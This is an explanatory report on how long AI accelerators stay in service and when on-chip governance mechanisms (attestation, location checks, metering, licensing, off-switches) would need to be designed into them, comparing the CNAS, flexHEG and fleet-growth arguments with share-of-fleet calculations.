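# How long AI accelerators stay in service, and when governance features must be designed into them

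## Accelerators, on-chip mechanisms and the different meanings of a chip's lifetime

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend series. Some researchers and officials want accelerators to have built-in functions that would let an outsider, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, check where a chip is or what it computes. Some versions would also let the outsider switch the chip off.

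Companies run their accelerators for years. A chip made without an on-chip governance mechanism stays outside the checks that rely on it until someone upgrades or scraps the chip, so chip design decisions today affect what regulators can see several years from now. How much a delay matters depends on how long chips stay in use, how fast the total stock grows, and how long designers need to add a new mechanism.

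### From a design to a data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most accelerators. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, these companies had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing power.

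Those two shares differ because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Analysts therefore usually count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, shipped about 800,000 TPUs, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* page converts to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per TPU. The unit reflects arithmetic speed but leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch's researchers estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a count in H100-equivalents probably overstates old chips' share of the capacity for that sort of work.

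A chip begins as a software model. Engineers lay it out and check it with electronic design automation programs, and they can license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, as *Introduction to AI chip making in China* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains. At tape-out, the finished design goes to the manufacturer. Changing the silicon after that requires new production masks and another pass through the factory, which is slow and expensive. The designer can still change the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, after sale. A function that needs new silicon therefore has to be in the design before tape-out, but one that fits into firmware may not have to be.

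TSMC in Taiwan then fabricates nearly all leading-edge accelerators, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the logic die in one package. The packaged chips are then mounted on circuit boards and go through final assembly. Data centers also need networking switches, host processors, storage, cooling and the building itself. Epoch AI leaves these out of its component costs. Huawei's chips are made separately because US export controls restricted the company's access to TSMC. A rule that binds Nvidia and TSMC would cover most of the world's new computing power but not Huawei's.

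### What an on-chip mechanism does

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into an accelerator or its board that lets an outside party verify or restrict how or where the chip is used. A similar term appears in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader term that also covers network cards and switches.

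Most of the proposals depend on attestation, a cryptographically signed report of a chip's identity and the software running on it. The chip signs the report with a private key that should never leave the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody altered it.

Location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a correct reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometers, and several servers together narrow the area. An owner who slows the reply only makes the estimate less precise, and a regulator can then assume that the chip is somewhere it is not allowed to be. The weak point is the signing key, because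 anyone who copies it onto a second chip can leave that one answering from a permitted country while the original works elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. It rates the software version of location checks "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no basic research.

Workload attestation extends the signed report from the chip's firmware to the job the chip runs. A developer could show that a training run left out a prohibited dataset, or that a safety evaluation ran and gave a certain result, without handing over the model or the code. Ansari lists workload attestation among the mechanisms that still need research and development before they are suitable for governance.

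In compute metering, a chip counts its clock cycles or arithmetic operations and signs the total, so that a developer cannot understate the size of a training run without being detected. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but developers supply the figures, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had an independent technical means of checking them. Even with accurate meters, a verifier has to know which chips took part in the run.

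An operating license uses the meter to enforce an allowance. Once the chip has used up the allowance, it stops or slows down until its owner loads a new license from the regulator or the manufacturer. O'Gara and colleagues describe three safeguards against cheating. The chip checks the license's signature against a public key in unmodifiable memory, a rising serial number makes old licenses useless, and the chip's own ID on the license stops one license from serving two chips. Intel already sells a similar service that unlocks certain processor features for a fee. The security circuitry seems to need little of the chip. In a design by the researcher James Petrie that Ansari summarizes, 10,000 separate security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

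Limits on interconnection are meant to restrict cluster size, because training the largest models takes thousands of chips with fast links between them. Under a "fixed set", a chip communicates at high speed only with the other members of its own pod. An adjustable cap sets a maximum number of partners, which an authority can raise or lower. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips could get around both limits at low cost by carrying a training run's averaged updates between nominally separate clusters. Methods of training over slow connections are also improving. Ansari rates the chip-level version speculative, and of the five kinds of mechanism it seems the most likely to lose value over time.

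### Security functions that chips already have

Current accelerators contain some of the necessary parts. Secure boot allows only firmware signed by the manufacturer to load at start-up, and it relies on a key fused into the silicon. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area that keeps code and data hidden from whoever operates the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes both, along with attestation, on Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and the later Blackwell generation.

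These protections no longer slow chips much, at least for running models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protections on and then off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Training lost 10 to 13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

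Nvidia built this protection to shield a cloud customer's data from the cloud operator, but in governance the suspected attacker is the person with physical possession of the chip, who has plenty of time and perhaps a state's budget. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. CNAS accordingly concludes that the technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it to enforce export controls. As a feasible next step, it suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that physical interference leaves marks an inspector can find, even if nothing prevents the interference.

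The protection also has less obvious gaps. It is optional. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page, customers choose which workloads to secure, and a chip computes just as well with the feature off. In the full protected mode, Nvidia disables the performance counters because they could leak a customer's activity, but the cheapest metering proposals would reuse those counters. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) piece together how Nvidia's system works and call it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so a rival government would have reason to hesitate before trusting its attestations.

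Scale is the gap closing fastest. Nvidia's Hopper servers can put eight GPUs into one protected environment, with the links between them unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts those links as well. Ansari, citing earlier work, writes that GPU confidential computing (the industry's name for this protection) does not yet support several GPUs at once, but that is out of date. Nvidia describes its newer Rubin platform as the first with a trusted execution environment across a whole rack, and the program of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, included a talk on Nvidia's multi-node version. Frontier training runs, though, can use more than 100,000 chips.

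### Four lifetimes, and one chip that has all of them

People who argue about how long accelerators last are often talking about different things. Physical life is the time until the hardware fails and nobody repairs it. Depreciation life is the number of years over which a company writes off the chip's cost in its accounts, as estimated in advance by managers. Economic life is the time over which running the chip earns more than its power, space and upkeep cost. It depends on the owner as much as on the chip, so a GPU that is no longer profitable in one data center may be profitable in another with cheaper electricity and less demanding customers.

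Another meaning of lifetime is how long a chip design is used in frontier training. Epoch AI's measure, frontier lifespan, runs from the design's public release to the publication of the last known model that trained on it and ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward that had left frontier training, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5. Frontier lifespan is counted from the design's release, while the other lifetimes are counted from the start of the individual chip's life, so a company that buys a GPU two years after its release gets two fewer years at the frontier than the design's frontier lifespan.

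The Nvidia A100, on sale from 2020, is a good test case because Epoch's researchers treat its time as a frontier chip as over. For the other meanings of lifetime, only general figures are available. Technology experts cited in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that an AI chip spends 18 months to three years training large models and then several more years on lighter work. For accounting lifetimes, the best source available here is a secondary compilation, *GPU Useful Life*, which lists depreciation schedules of four years at Nebius, five at Lambda and six at CoreWeave, all of which rent out accelerators.

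| Meaning of lifetime | Answer for an A100 installed in 2020 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time in frontier training | Over between late 2022 and late 2024 | Range for recent designs, Epoch AI |
| Depreciation life | Over in 2024, 2025 or 2026, depending on the owner | Company schedules in *GPU Useful Life* |
| Economic life | Large-scale training until some time between late 2021 and 2023, then several years of lighter work | Expert estimates, CNN |
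| Physical life | No set date | Each unit runs until a part fails and nobody repairs it |

The experts' figure for training is shorter than Epoch's median. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch counts up to the last large published model trained on a chip, and most operators will have moved their largest jobs to newer chips before then. None of the rows shows when the last A100 is taken out of service.

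For governance, the lifetime that matters is service life, the time from a chip's installation until nobody runs it any more. It can span several owners, and only physical failure puts a hard limit on it. Nvidia's A100 predates the company's trusted execution environments, which arrived with Hopper, so every A100 still running lacks the hardware that a firmware update might build on in newer chips.

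The same confusion appears in the technical literature. O'Gara and colleagues assume a lifetime of around three years for accelerators, without specifying which kind of lifetime, and count it as a security benefit because attackers who break one generation's protections would have to start again on the next. If three years is how long a chip stays at the frontier, older chips remain in service after that with their broken protections, and the benefit is much smaller.

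### The timing question

Suppose that accelerators with working mechanisms begin to ship in year X. In a later year Y, the computing power without mechanisms is whatever companies installed before X and still run, plus anything sold since X by designers outside the rule. Its absolute amount matters as well as its share of all computing power in service, because a small share of a very large stock may still be enough to train a dangerous model. The decision to introduce mechanisms has to come before X by the lead time, which is the period from the start of work on a mechanism to its shipment in new chips. CNAS estimates that the technical work alone takes 18 months to four years, so work on mechanisms due in chips at the start of 2030 would have to begin between the start of 2026 and the middle of 2028.

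Responses to this calculation fall into four groups. Some, including CNAS, want to build the features in now, arguing that a mechanism can sit unused in a chip until it is needed, but that adding one later may not be possible. Others rely on fleet growth. Epoch estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so this group expects chips without the features to become a small part of the total even if all of them keep running. A third group would upgrade installed chips through firmware or extra hardware. O'Gara and colleagues call this approach especially valuable because the stock of chips without mechanisms grows with every year of delay. Opponents of any mandatory deadline object to the surveillance and central control that such features make possible. They can point to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a government back door that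 the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s and that never came into wide use.

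## The case for building mechanisms into new chips now

Supporters of early installation see it mainly as a way to keep options open. In the January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date, and a government could also have it require a current operating license. A government can mandate such a module long before deciding how to use it. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote that mandated features "need not be used immediately" and, once in place, allow a quick response to a new threat.

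A government that waited for clear danger before developing these mechanisms would probably get them after it needed them. CNAS expected them to take months to develop and deploy at best, and more likely years. It also thought that the need for strong controls could become urgent within several years if AI capabilities kept growing as they had in 2022 and 2023. O'Gara and colleagues similarly say that research cannot be "purely reactive" because hardware changes take so long to reach production.

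CNAS also saw a nearer-term use for these mechanisms in export control. The US controls on AI chips are hard to enforce, and broader controls do more harm to American chip companies. If chips could be made not to work for unauthorized users, companies could sell to more countries. That benefit would begin with the first exported chips, so there is a reason to install the mechanisms early even if the feared dangers never appear.

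### Whether a mechanism can sit idle

Leaving a mechanism unused until it is needed works well for attestation, because an owner who wants to prove something about a training run has good reason to install whatever software the verifier asks for.

Enforcement is harder to postpone. In *Part II* of a three-part report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. An extra processor monitors an accelerator's work from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and applies rules that authorized parties can update. Petrie and Aarne note that owners could decline to install an update that restricts them. They propose licenses that expire, with each new license naming the oldest software version the chip may run. But this works only on chips that already need licenses when the new rule arrives. A government that wants to bind unwilling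 owners later has to run a licensing system from the day of sale, even if it approves every request.

A stronger design leaves even less to add later. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which a chip has thousands of security blocks, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Every block's usage allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and its logic stays off until an authorizer signs a license for a random number that the block has just generated.

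A chip with these blocks does no useful work until somebody starts issuing licenses. Petrie also wants the public key that checks the signatures wired permanently into the silicon, so somebody has to create the matching private key before tape-out. The holder can later share or transfer the private key, but the question of who gets this authority comes up at the start.

CNAS's module is less demanding because it would require licenses only where a government applied that rule. CNAS still wants the module to make users install security patches, which is already a standing power over other people's chips. Installing mechanisms early does let a government act faster. But to act quickly against unwilling owners, it must hold some authority over their chips from the beginning, which is what opponents of a mandate object to.

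### The growing pool of chips without mechanisms

The other half of the case concerns the chips that companies buy in the meantime. O'Gara and colleagues worry about the growing pool of these chips, which lack mechanisms and are therefore harder to govern. Makers sell more of them each year, owners keep them running, and nobody can add circuits to finished silicon. Each year of delay therefore adds chips that a later rule cannot fully reach.

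Chips built without mechanisms are harder to govern at any rate of growth and for any service life. How much harder depends on what else inspectors can do. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, on international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expected large stocks of recent chips without mechanisms to remain after a mandate. They planned for a census based on chipmakers' records, a registry, and random inspections to check that owners still have their chips and have not built them into a powerful undeclared cluster. They thought the census could reach most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of them and must keep records for export control. They were less hopeful about secret government data centers, because it would be very difficult to prove that none exist.

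They also observed that stockpiles of old chips undermine a system only if it is meant to uphold rules for everyone. A developer who has to show what happens in one declared data center can fill it with new chips, so the number of old ones running elsewhere matters little. The growing pool is therefore mainly a problem for worldwide rules, although Aarne and Petrie expected most real policy goals to need some worldwide assurance.

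The step about finished silicon also holds without any assumption about growth, but it covers less than it seems to. It is strongest for a design like Petrie's, where an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie is mainly concerned with a covert project that has a billion dollars and tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and adding a part to a circuit board can't provide this kind of protection. Petrie and Aarne give another reason for building the monitoring processor into the main chip. Printing both with the same production masks makes it harder for a thief to divert chips before the processor is added.

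A company that buys chips today gives up the strongest protection for as long as it runs them, but it may still be able to add weaker protection later. CNAS wanted to begin with firmware updates on exported chips and to harden the hardware over later generations.

O'Gara and colleagues favor upgrades because the pool of chips is growing, and they consider major changes to accelerator designs less promising because those could take several years to reach production. Petrie also co-authored that paper and has worked on both kinds of mechanism. The growing pool is a reason to act quickly, but it does not settle whether to do so with new silicon or with upgrades.

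Only the steps about the number of chips depend on growth and service life. Suppose companies bought the same amount of computing power every year and ran each chip for five years. The stock of chips without mechanisms would stop growing after five years, because owners would retire as much computing power as they bought. If mechanisms arrived at the start of 2029 instead of 2028, one extra year's purchases would lack them, and the last of those chips would go out of service at the end of 2033. The delay would therefore matter only if somebody needed the mechanisms before 2034.

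Epoch AI has estimated that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, each year of delay multiplies the computing power that lacks mechanisms by about 2.3. But once new chips ship with mechanisms, the same growth shrinks the old chips' share of the total, so it also supports the case for waiting.

The longer chips stay in service, the stronger the case for starting early. O'Gara and colleagues assume a service life of around three years, which would make their own argument fairly weak. If chips last three years, a one-year delay makes no difference to any danger that arrives more than three years after the later start.

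### Why Petrie and Aarne chose 2027

One of the six design goals for flexHEG was readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, companies had announced very large data centers for the years up to 2030. They cite OpenAI's Stargate project and xAI's plan for a million GPUs in Memphis. They reasoned that AI development after 2030 may run on the same hardware and infrastructure, even if transformative AI arrives several years later. If the mechanisms were left out of this build-out, they would then be missing from the machines developers were using when transformative AI arrived. Petrie and Aarne also wanted a system that fits different makers' chips at short notice, in case governments agree on a treaty without years of joint preparation.

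The strength of this argument depends on spending after 2030. If companies' purchases of computing power keep growing exponentially, the chips of 2027 will be a small part of what developers use in the 2030s. Petrie and Aarne estimate, from Epoch's data on Nvidia chips, that a generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. If purchases level off, chips from the build-out will stay useful for longer, and failing to build mechanisms into the 2027 chips would matter much more.

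They explain in a footnote that growth might slow because by 2030 it would start to need a significant fraction of electricity production. The target makes most sense as insurance against such a slowdown. The buildings and power supplies will probably outlast the chips, but they lock in very little, since an owner can put newer chips into an old building.

Petrie and Aarne guessed that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs could take one to four years. If integration went smoothly, they allowed two to four years for a version that outside developers would deliver by firmware or add to existing machines. The 2027 date was therefore ambitious from the start, since it fell towards the quick end of both ranges.

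In the companion volume they also give a reason not to rush. Commercial chip designers hurry to stay ahead of competitors and typically compromise on security testing, while a patient, open process with expert review would probably produce much more secure chips. In the same volume, they expected governments to begin with an interim standard that was merely better than nothing and agree on a permanent one later. In that case, the chips that the 2027 target is meant to cover would carry the weakest version of the mechanism.

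### Concentrated chipmaking as a second deadline

Governments can require mechanisms in new chips only if they have power over the companies that make them. CNAS counted this as an advantage, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within a few allied countries, and only they would have to coordinate. Ansari expects the allies to lose this leverage once other countries can make competitive chips, in about 2032 on a pessimistic view and about 2036 on an optimistic one. Using estimates from the full CNAS report, Ansari allows six to eight years or more to develop the most important mechanisms and spread them widely enough. Work that began in spring 2026 would then finish in 2032 at the earliest and perhaps after 2034, which is before the optimistic date but probably too late for the pessimistic one.

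Ansari offers the two dates as scenarios, without deriving them from a model. Ansari cites studies that disagree widely about China's progress. One describes its chipmaking as "generations behind" in key segments, another finds that domestic chips approach parity with recent Western designs, and a third reports that most assessments put self-sufficiency years if not decades away. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own chipmaking. If mandatory mechanisms put off foreign buyers in the same way, the mandate would help close the window in which it can work.

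This deadline doesn't depend on assumptions about growth or service life, but the benefit of meeting it does. Aarne and Petrie point out that nothing in the hardware could stop a country with its own chip production from leaving the mechanisms out of its new chips. A mandate that takes effect before the deadline therefore covers the chips that companies buy while the leverage lasts, and its benefit lasts as long as those chips run and make up a meaningful share of the total. The benefit would last longer if the newer chipmaking countries joined an agreement in the meantime, and CNAS expects trustworthy verification to widen the range of possible agreements.

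Besides concentration, Ansari sees better methods of training across distant sites and more efficient algorithms closing the window. Both advances would weaken the mechanisms no matter how early they were installed.

Ansari argues that governments should first fund research on the flexHEG architecture and the embedded off-switch, and begin to coordinate on chip registries and hardware security specifications, rather than mandate the mechanisms now. Neither mechanism has been fabricated or tested against physical attack, and a law that treated them as finished would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility.

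*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, rebuilding.tech's proposal for the Bureau of Industry and Security, suggests a middle course. The bureau, which runs US export controls, could write the requirement now and stagger the compliance dates. Location checks, which can use functions that advanced chips already have, could be required with little delay, while other mechanisms may need years of research.

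### What has happened since 2024

The people who made these arguments still want the mechanisms, but the dates have moved later. In December 2024 CNAS (2024) released a working paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri that again proposed hardware mechanisms, this time with an emphasis on export controls that buyers evade through shell companies. It came with a warning that the category covers a broad range of designs, some of them undesirable. Petrie's off-switch paper of September 2025 is for "upcoming generations" of chips and gives no year. He grants that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to displace older ones. In April 2026 Ansari repeated the CNAS estimate of January 2024 without shortening it for any progress made in the two years since.

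Counting from early 2026, the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that tamper-proof mechanisms could be widely deployed in about 2032 to 2037, and tamper-evident mechanisms retrofitted to existing machines in about 2029 to 2033. The post presents these dates as feasible but does not call them likely. It starts from CNAS's estimates and subtracts about a year for progress. Ansari's dates use development times from the same CNAS report, so the two sets of dates are not independent.

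CNAS had asked the White House for an executive order to set up a working group, led by the federal standards agency NIST, to get mechanisms into all export-controlled data-center chips. It had cited the reporting rule for large training runs in an existing executive order as one use for the mechanisms, but the next administration revoked that order in January 2025.

US policymakers instead took up a narrower measure, location verification. According to the forum post, the US AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended exploring it for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, also includes it, though the bill was still at an early stage when the post appeared. Nvidia seems to have added location verification as an optional feature. Location checks can run on chips that companies have already bought, so early design decisions matter least for this mechanism.

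Research funding has also been short. Petrie and Aarne outlined a program for outside researchers that would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. FlexHEG projects had received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024, and the developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. By early 2026, one post reported finding no active flexHEG project. A couple of startups, including Tamper Sec, were working on physical protection for servers.

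The author attributes the stall to companies' weak incentives to adopt hardware security, which takes a lot of funding and brings in little revenue. To get around this problem, CNAS had proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip companies access to certain export markets if they built a specified set of security features, so that future sales would pay for the research.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new flexHEG project would need at least two years to reach its first deployments. If one had started in early 2026, it would deploy in 2028 at the earliest, when about half of the 2025–2030 build-out would already be over.

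## The case that fleet growth makes a late start tolerable

If mechanisms cannot reach new chips before 2028 or later, a government could still accept the delay, reasoning that chips bought in the meantime will soon be a small part of the total. Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, makes this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Gomes wants AI models to stay freely downloadable, with safeguards in the hardware that runs them. Gomes grants that chips without attestation will keep running for years, leaving a significant fraction of the world's computing power outside any hardware rules, but considers this a real limitation rather than a fatal one, because governance only "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". If every new accelerator ships with attestation, the ungoverned fraction shrinks as new chips arrive.

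Gomes's precedents are the phaseout of leaded gasoline and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that ended production of ozone-depleting chemicals. In both cases regulators put stricter standards on new production and allowed a transition of several years. The comparison is weaker for harm, because old refrigerators do damage roughly in proportion to their number, while one large cluster of old chips may be enough to train a dangerous model.

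Gomes gives no growth rate or dates, so the argument does not show how long the transition would last. Epoch AI's sales data allow an estimate.

### How much computing power there is and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Fewer were running, because data centers take time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, the total sold by the end of September 2025. If it takes two, about 12 million were running, the total sold by the end of June. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that the computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which would bring the total from about 12 million to a little over 30 million H100-equivalents.

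This total is an upper limit on the installed base because its source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, counts chips that are ready for installation and doesn't subtract retired ones. Epoch AI works out most of the numbers from company revenue and estimated prices, and its range for a single chip in a single quarter usually spans a factor of about two. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, but they may be a little low for the newest chips. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million.

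Epoch has published several growth rates, and they measure different things.

| Growth per year | What is growing | Whose chips | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | Computing power in place, minus failed chips | Nvidia | 2019 to end of 2024 |
| 3.3-fold | Computing power sold each quarter | All major designers | 2022 to 2025 |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power sold each quarter | All major designers | Since 2024 |
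| 2.6-fold | All computing power sold to date | All major designers | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total available capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), look only at the period since 2024, after that surge, and find 2.5-fold growth. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then but does not find them statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which did not yet appear in the company's sales for the quarter ending in July 2026.

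The 2.3-fold rate is the growth rate of a stock. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, but it responds slowly to a surge in sales, so the two rates can differ for several years afterward. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2024, about 5.3 million of them in 2024. Because so little of the stock was older than that, it tripled in 2025, even though companies installed only 2.7 times as much as in 2024.

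The growth rate of sales is the right one for estimating how fast older chips lose their share. The 2.5-fold figure is the most recent and excludes the 2023 surge.

Epoch AI estimates that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of the total computing power of Nvidia chips about four years after its introduction. Ampere, the A100's generation from 2020, made up 87% of the total at the end of 2022 and 21% at the end of 2024. Its computing power rose by about a tenth over those two years, but its share fell because companies installed so many of the newer Hopper chips. The estimate assumes an average chip life of five years, so it is not evidence of how long Ampere chips last.

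The four years are counted from a generation's launch, so they include the time when Nvidia was still selling it. If every new chip carried a mechanism from a certain day, older chips would fall below half of the fleet much sooner, in about nine months if the fleet grew 2.5-fold a year.

### Working out the share of older chips

Suppose that the rate at which companies install computing power grows by a constant factor each year, that every chip runs for exactly L years, and that every chip installed from year 0 onward carries the mechanism. The yearly installation rate at time t is then R × e^(gt), where R is the rate in year 0 and g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor (0.916 for 2.5-fold growth).

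After n years, with n smaller than L, the chips in service are those that companies installed between time n − L and time n. Adding up (integrating) the installations over that period gives the total:

total = (R/g) × e^(gn) × (1 − e^(−gL))

Of these, the chips without mechanisms are the ones from before year 0, which companies installed between time n − L and time 0:

unmodified = (R/g) × (1 − e^(g(n−L)))

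Dividing the second by the first removes R, and the unmodified share is:

share = (e^(−gn) − e^(−gL)) / (1 − e^(−gL))

If sales do not grow, the fleet consists of L equal years of purchases, n of which have mechanisms, so the unmodified share is 1 − n/L. With or without growth, that share reaches zero after L years.

The term e^(−gn) is the yearly growth factor raised to the power −n. With 2.5-fold yearly growth, a service life of six years and a date three years after the start, 2.5^(−3) is 0.064 and 2.5^(−6) is 0.004. The share is (0.064 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.004), or about 6%.

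| Yearly growth in installations | Service life | Unmodified after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4 years | 38% | 14% | 4% |
| 2.5-fold | 6 years | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.5-fold | 8 years | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 4 years | 58% | 31% | 12% |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years | 63% | 39% | 23% |
| 1.5-fold | 8 years | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| 1.2-fold | 4 years | 68% | 41% | 19% |
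| 1.2-fold | 6 years | 75% | 54% | 37% |
| 1.2-fold | 8 years | 78% | 60% | 45% |
| None | 4 years | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| None | 6 years | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| None | 8 years | 88% | 75% | 63% |

Recent sales provide a rough check on the 2.5-fold rows. The total computing power sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so chips sold before mid-2025 made up 1/2.6, or 38%, of the mid-2026 total. The formula gives 40% after one year.

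Service life hardly matters while growth is fast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, doubling it from four years to eight adds only about two percentage points to the three-year figure, because companies were installing less than a hundredth as much computing power six years ago as they are now. At 1.2-fold growth, the same change adds 26 points, because they were installing a third as much six years ago.

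Even if nobody ever retired a chip, older chips would make up only 6.4% of the fleet after three years of 2.5-fold annual growth. Owners may have reasons to keep old chips longer once new ones come with rules. Gomes warns that overly strict rules could push users towards ungoverned alternatives, and accelerators without a governance mechanism are one such alternative. While sales grow this fast, keeping old chips longer cannot raise their share by much.

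Epoch's researchers found the same thing in their own estimates. In the Nvidia analysis, they tried average chip lives of three, five and nine years, and the estimated growth rate was 2.3-fold each time. Service life had more effect on the estimated stock of computing power, which was about 3 × 10^21 operations per second with three-year lives and 4 × 10^21 with nine-year lives.

The choice among Epoch's growth rates matters only a little more. With a six-year service life, the share after three years would be about 8% at 2.3-fold growth and 3% at 3.3-fold. A slowdown to rates near the lower half of the table would make a larger difference, and Epoch sees no guarantee that spending on AI hardware will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

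The formula can also give the number of years needed to reach a target share. With a six-year service life and 2.5-fold growth, older chips fall to 10% of the total after about two and a half years. This takes five years at 1.2-fold growth and almost five and a half without growth. A government that wanted no more than 10% of computing power to lack mechanisms at the start of 2032 could therefore begin in mid-2029 if growth stayed at 2.5-fold, but would have to begin around the end of 2026 if growth soon slowed to 1.2-fold.

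### Growth that changes, and chips that wait to be installed

A constant growth rate is the least realistic of the assumptions. The rows without growth describe a fleet whose owners have bought the same amount every year for a long time. If sales instead grew 2.5-fold a year up to year 0 and then stayed flat, the fleet at year 0 would equal only about 13 months of purchases at the year-0 rate. With a six-year service life, chips bought before year 0 would still make up about 25% of the total after three years, compared with 6% if growth had continued and 50% if there had never been any. The 25% would be 18% with a four-year service life and 26% with an eight-year one.

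If growth suddenly stopped, dilution would slow a lot, but the advantage of earlier rapid growth would remain. Older chips would linger, and their share of the fleet would fall only as companies bought more chips or retired old ones. From the third year on, retirement would matter more and more.

Assuming that all chips last equally long can lead to an underestimate of the share of the fleet without mechanisms late in the transition. Suppose that sales are flat and that half of the computing power sold runs for four years and the other half for eight. With the average lifetime, L = 6, the formula gives a share of zero after six years. But one sixth of the fleet would still lack mechanisms, because the longer-lived chips sold in the last two years before the start would still be running. A regulator who expects slow growth therefore needs to know both the average lifetime and how many chips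 last much longer.

Installation also adds a delay. The formula treats chips as running from the day they arrive, but Epoch's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 assumes a lag of one quarter. If a government counts from the first shipment of chips with mechanisms, the changeover in data centers comes three months later, and the share without mechanisms after three years is almost 8% instead of 6%.

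Older chips make up an even smaller share of the capacity for running AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Chips from before mid-2025 made up 22% of that capacity by mid-2026, rather than 38%. The measure, which the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. Memory size and the speed of links between chips therefore matter a lot, and Nvidia's newer GPUs do well.

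There are two reasons not to rely on the faster rate. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput. Epoch also expects growth to slow. It estimates that a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, from the Hopper generation, but that the next platform, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. A prudent planner would use the figures for raw computing power, since old chips would then be no bigger a problem in agent work than expected.

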